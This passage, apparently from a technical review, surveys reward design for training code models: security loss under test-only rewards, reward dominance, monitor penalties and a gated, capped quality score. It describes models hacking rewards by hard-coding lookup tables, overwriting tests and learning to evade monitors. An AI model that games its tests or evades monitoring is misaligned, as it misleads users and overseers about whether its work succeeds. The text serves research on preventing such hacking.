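| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

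On SafeSQL, training with a reward only for passing tests almost eliminated secure code. The share of secure code from two smaller models also fell, from 54% and 46% to below 10%. This is clearer evidence of neglect of unrewarded qualities than the loss of readability in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, because it concerns code and because adding a second score to the same training prevented the harm. For a user who needs code that both works and is secure, training on tests alone was much worse than no training.

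Besides removing failing programs, training here reduced the share of secure programs among those that passed the tests from 91% to 4%. Yao and colleagues don't explain the drop, but inserting the user's text directly into a query may be the easier way to get a right answer.

A weaker reward for tests might have preserved more of the original security, but it would probably have lost some of the 22-point gain in passing programs. REAL kept nearly all of that gain. On APPS+, only 15.8% of the programs were maintainable to begin with, so a weaker reward would have had almost no maintainability to preserve. A model can gain a quality that the reference model lacks only through a reward or better examples.

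One weakness of the experiment is that it used the same analyzers to provide the reward and to evaluate the result. Yao and colleagues report no human ratings, and code with complete type annotations can still be hard to change.

### When extra scores crowd out the tests

Adding measures can also make a model worse at the main task. Ouyang and colleagues worked with diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. As described earlier, DiffuCoder did better with a reward for its Pylint score than with one for passing tests. But a reward for returning any code, whatever its quality, worked almost as well on HumanEval, scoring 65.2 against 67.1 for Pylint. Most of the gain on HumanEval may therefore have little to do with Pylint's analysis.

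They also added the other rewards to the tests, for DiffuCoder and a second model, Dream-Coder. The "format" reward is for returning any code, and the "similarity" reward compares a program with a reference solution.

| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Tests and format | 48.0 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
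| Tests, format, syntax and Pylint | 54.1 | 10.8 | 70.3 | 3.9 |
| All of these and similarity | 53.9 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 11.1 |

Every combination of rewards lowered DiffuCoder's score on the harder LiveCodeBench problems. The format and syntax rewards soon approached their maximum, and the total reward rose without a matching rise in tests passed. Ouyang and colleagues call this *reward dominance* and recommend balancing the rewards or making some conditional on others. Dream-Coder had done very badly on LiveCodeBench when rewarded for tests alone, and most combinations helped it. All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

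### Penalizing detected hacks

A quality score does little against hacking, since a model can hack with a lookup table that is written as tidy code. Developers can instead use a monitor to detect hacks during training and subtract a penalty from the reward when it finds one. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong and Engels, 2026) compared such penalties in three settings, including one where a coding model can overwrite its tests. Monitors that gave the model more information during training suppressed hacking better, but the model also learned to evade them more often. Including easier problems reduced hacking, as Wu and Tang had found.

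The ICML conference version reports that improved monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to zero in the two settings without code. The later version says only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training. A related workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained where hacking was impossible, but warns of imperfect monitors and variation between runs.

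Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a monitor to recognize shortcuts from a model's internal activations while it writes code. They used the monitor to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the reward

(1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0) − λ·(monitor's score, from 0 to 1)

Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats. With the penalty weight λ set to 2 or 10, the share fell to between 1% and 5%. The model also solved more problems, because the penalty removed the incentive to cheat. Honest solutions that also passed hidden tests made up 16% to 17% of all attempts, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty.

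This penalty has to be strong. At λ = 0.5, a hack that the monitor detects with certainty still gets a reward of 0.5, while an honest failure gets 0. At λ = 2, such a hack gets −1. Cheats made up 81% of passing solutions at λ = 0.5 and 30% at λ = 1. Raising the KL penalty was no substitute, since cheating dominated without the monitor at both β = 0.0001 and β = 0.1. Even β = 0.1 is a weak restraint, because the formula for the best policy would still multiply a passing hack's probability by about 22,000.

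These cheating rates are unusually high because the prompt told the model to pass by any means necessary and said that printing the expected outputs would count as success. The monitor also took a lot of work to prepare. Jiang and colleagues labelled 173,561 coding attempts, mostly using individual judgments by GPT-5.4. An inaccurate monitor can also penalize honest solutions. With λ = 10, the average penalty on honest passing solutions late in training was 0.05 with their monitor but 1.99 with an alternative, about twice the reward for passing.

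### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the developer must know in advance | Cost in measured performance | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | How far the policy can safely move | Slower honest learning, especially on hard tasks | Loss of good habits; some rare hacks |
| Cap or pass threshold | What level is good enough | Improvements beyond that level | Sacrificing quality for extreme scores |
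| Quality score | How to measure the quality | 0 to 2.4 points for REAL's 7B model; almost 9 for OLMo | Neglect of that quality |
| Penalty for detected hacks | What hacks look like | Honest solutions flagged by mistake | Hacking |

Limiting how far the policy moves doesn't require a list of hacks or of qualities the metric misses, so it offers some protection against harms nobody has thought of. It usually also slows the learning of honest solutions, although the prompt-only penalty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* may avoid this.

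Measuring more works well for problems that a developer can identify, but the measures don't stay reliable. The Qwen Team argues that tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but cover little of what users want. Language models can judge much more, but a stronger policy may learn to exploit them, and human experts can't grade as many programs as training requires. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. A moderate KL penalty could give them time to rebuild, because it slows the policy's shift towards behaviour that the current checks miss.

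### A test gate with a capped quality score

The approaches can also work together. A *test gate* pays the quality score only to programs that pass every test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used one to reward good reasoning before the code:

format + pass + (reasoning score, if the program passes)

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The researchers warn that if failing programs could also earn the reasoning score, a model might raise it without writing better programs. When only passing programs could earn it, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% across several code benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained on format and tests alone. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compares scores with and without this kind of gate for a model that writes tests. The model hacked the ungated score, and awarding it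 only after full success reduced the problem. Kadam's review similarly found that revising code to satisfy an analyzer preserved correctness mainly where the program also had to pass a test or similar check.

The developer can add a cap to the readability reward. Suppose a failing program earns 0 and a passing one earns 1 + 0.5·min(q, 0.8), where q is a quality score between 0 and 1. The table compares this reward with one that uses Robeyns and Aitchison's weights, 0.3 for tests and 0.5 for quality, for four date programs in one GRPO group. The padded parser is a clear parser with needless comments that raise its quality score.

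| Program | q | Weighted sum | Advantage | Gate and cap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file, fails | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.79 | 0 | −1.70 |
| Tangled parser, passes | 0.3 | 0.45 | −1.14 | 1.15 | +0.28 |
| Clear parser, passes | 0.8 | 0.70 | +0.61 | 1.40 | +0.71 |
| Padded parser, passes | 1.0 | 0.80 | +1.31 | 1.40 | +0.71 |

Under the weighted sum, the padded parser earns the most, and the empty file earns more than the tangled parser, even though the tangled parser works. The gate puts every passing program above every failing one. The cap keeps padding from raising the reward. Without the cap, the padded parser would earn 1.50 and again have the highest advantage.

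The gate also provides a training signal when every program passes. If a group has one tangled parser and three parsers at or above the cap, the advantages are −1.73 and +0.58. As with the style check worth 0.01, shrinking the bonus would not change these values. The cap does end the incentive to raise the quality score once all four programs reach 0.8, because their advantages are then zero.

However, requiring more than a pass weakens the selection bound. Suppose 12 of the 20 passing programs in the example are clear, and only those 12 reach the cap. If training keeps just these programs in their original proportions, any unscored harm can grow by a factor of 8.3, compared with 5 when passing the tests was enough. If only 5 are clear, the factor is 20. The share of hacks can grow too. If both lookup tables count as clear, they make up one in six of the 12 top-scoring programs instead of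 one in ten of the passing ones. Adding hidden date strings to the gate would remove both tables, which a quality score or cap can't be relied on to do.
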